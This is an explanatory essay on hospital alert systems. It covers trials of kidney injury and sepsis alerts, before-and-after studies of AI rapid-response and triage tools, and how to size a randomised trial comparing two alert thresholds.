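In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested a pop-up alert in six US hospitals. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, which doctors often overlook because it causes no symptoms. The software detected the injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and randomly assigned 6,030 patients to a visible alert or a silent one. The visible alert appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record. If the clinician agreed or disagreed with the alert, it did not reappear for that clinician for 48 hours.

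Almost none of these alerts were false in the usual sense, because the patients met the standard definition of kidney injury. The alerts led doctors to order intravenous fluids slightly more often (for 38.4% of patients with alerts and 34.8% of those without) and to record the diagnosis more often. Yet 21.3% of patients with alerts died, needed dialysis or got worse within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of those without (relative risk 1.02, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

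Before the trial, the investigators decided that only a 20% relative reduction would justify interrupting clinicians. The confidence interval rules out a benefit that large, so by their own standard the alert was not worth having, even though it would have done very well in a study of accuracy. Wilson and colleagues note that kidney injury has many causes and no proven treatment, so a doctor may have no useful way to respond to an accurate warning.

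The results were worse in the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients:

| | With alert | Without alert | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, dialysis or worse kidney injury, non-teaching hospitals | 24.3% | 16.3% | 1.49 (1.12–1.98) |
| Death, non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |

In the teaching hospitals, the relative risk of death was 0.89 (interval 0.74 to 1.06). The investigators had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Taken at face value, the figures for the non-teaching hospitals mean one extra death for every 14 patients with an alert. An effect that large is hard to believe from a pop-up that mainly offered urine tests, blood tests and scans, and the recorded changes in care did not appear to account for it. Chance probably explains part of the difference.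 Still, a service can't dismiss a result like this, and the safety board might have noticed it sooner if its interim checks hadn't combined all six hospitals.

Alerts may work better when they are tied to a specific action. Wilson's group later tested an alert for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that can harm the kidneys. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports that doctors stopped more of these drugs, but outcomes improved only in a subgroup of the more than 5,000 patients. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found no reduction in deaths across 13 studies of kidney alerts, but less worsening of the kidney injury. The alerts were also associated with more dialysis, which could mean either better treatment or overtreatment.

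### Sepsis alerts in Saudi Arabia

The SCREEN trial, by Arabi and colleagues, had a better result. It took place in 45 wards of five Saudi hospitals between 2019 and 2021 and, according to NEJM Journal Watch, included 60,000 patients. The alert scored breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness, and went off when at least two were abnormal. It went to the patient's nurse and physician, who were trained in how to respond and expected to acknowledge it.

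Critical Care Reviews describes the design as a stepped-wedge cluster trial. All 45 wards began with silent alerts. Every two months, five more wards switched to visible alerts, in random order, until all of them had switched. For most of the trial, the investigators could therefore compare wards with and without visible alerts in the same month. Fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when the alerts were visible.

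This is some of the strongest evidence that an alert can save lives, even one based on a crude score. The trial randomised whole wards, so a ward's nurses had either visible alerts or silent ones at any given time, and the results include the effects of extra work and alarm fatigue. The main weakness is that visible alerts became more common as the trial went on, and the COVID-19 pandemic began a few months after it started. The analysis can adjust for changes that affected all the wards alike, but less easily for a wave of infections that filled some wards and not others.

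Sepsis has an effective early treatment, which is a plausible reason that the sepsis alerts worked and the kidney alerts didn't. But the two trials also differed in training, in who got the alert and in whether anyone had to acknowledge it. As with the heart failure trials, nobody randomised these differences, so comparing the trials can't show which one explains the results.

### Two before-and-after studies from 2026

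Hospitals often introduce an alert everywhere at once and compare outcomes with those of earlier patients. Nahass and colleagues used this approach to study an AI system that automatically called the rapid response team, the critical care staff who come to a ward when a patient is deteriorating. Xi's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (2026) reports fewer inpatient deaths and more calls to the team. Taylor and colleagues studied an AI tool that supports nurses' triage decisions in an emergency department. Xi's *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that, with the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care and patients moved through the department faster.

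Both results are promising, but this design can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of other changes. The later patients may have been less ill, the hospital may have hired more nurses, or deaths may already have been falling. Hospitals also tend to introduce an alert after a bad year, and the next year is often better even without one. The increase in rapid response calls is the least surprising finding, since the system made the calls itself. Identifying critically ill patients more accurately matters only if it leads to better care, and Taylor's accuracy result doesn't show that it did.

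Research on kidney alerts gives a rough idea of how far non-randomised studies can mislead. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a report of a randomised trial, notes that seven of ten earlier non-randomised studies found that patients did better. The three earlier randomised trials were less favourable, and some groups of patients may have come to harm. The AI systems could still be as good as they look, because they detect different problems from kidney alerts and prompt different responses. But a hospital that plans to introduce an alert ward by ward could draw lots for the order, as the SCREEN investigators did, and get much better evidence for little extra effort.

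### A trial of two thresholds

These trials all compared alerts with no alerts, or monitoring with no monitoring. To find out whether extra escalations help, investigators would have to compare two thresholds in the same system. For example, half the nursing teams in a home monitoring programme could phone patients whose risk is 5% or more, and the other half could phone those whose risk is 2% or more. If the model, staffing and instructions are otherwise identical, any difference beyond chance comes from the extra alerts between 2% and 5%, including the delays they cause for other patients.

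Randomising teams helps avoid a problem in the kidney trial, where the same doctors treated patients in both groups. The pop-ups may have tired the doctors and slowed their responses to everyone, which the comparison couldn't have revealed. The pop-ups may also have taught them to look for kidney injury, which would have benefited patients without an alert too.

The trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of patients needed is roughly

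patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who come to serious harm at each threshold. Randomising teams takes more patients, because those who share a team tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 patients per team and 1% of the variation in outcomes due to the team, the total roughly doubles. In the table below, 10% of patients come to serious harm at the higher threshold.

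| Serious harm at the lower threshold | Total, randomising patients | Total, randomising teams |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2,700 | 5,400 |
| 9% | 27,000 | 54,000 |
| 9.5% | 110,000 | 220,000 |

The first row assumes a 30% reduction, as large as the fall in deaths from the whole TIM-HF2 programme. Extra alerts are unlikely to achieve that, because they concern the patients least likely to be in danger. Detecting the effect in the second row would require a trial nearly the size of SCREEN.

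A trial in emergency departments would need even more patients. At the upper end of Ashour's projection, AI triage would miss only 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits. If one in ten of those patients would otherwise have died, and 1% of all patients die, the trial would need more than two million visits to detect the difference in deaths. Investigators would have to settle for a more common outcome, such as the time until a critically ill patient gets treatment.

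A trial can be smaller if it randomises only the alerts that the two thresholds treat differently. When a patient's risk is between 2% and 5%, the software shows half of the alerts, chosen at random, and hides the rest. If 2% of the patients with hidden alerts come to serious harm, and a call would halve that, about 4,600 alerts would be enough. This design measures the benefit to patients who get the extra calls, but it misses most of the harm to others because the same busy nurses care for both groups. A service could run this trial first and randomise teams only if the calls help.

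Even a clearly positive trial wouldn't justify every extra alert. If the whole difference in deaths in TIM-HF2 was real, the programme prevented about 27 deaths, or one for every 160 phone calls about readings. Many services would accept that ratio, but it is an average over all the calls, and it includes any deaths prevented by the monthly interviews and patient education.

A trial of two thresholds would have the same problem, because the average benefit can be good even when many calls weren't worth making. If nearly all the benefit came from calls to patients whose risk was close to 5%, the service should choose a threshold between the two in the trial. It would know this only if the investigators had planned to analyse higher-risk and lower-risk calls separately and had recruited enough patients to do so.
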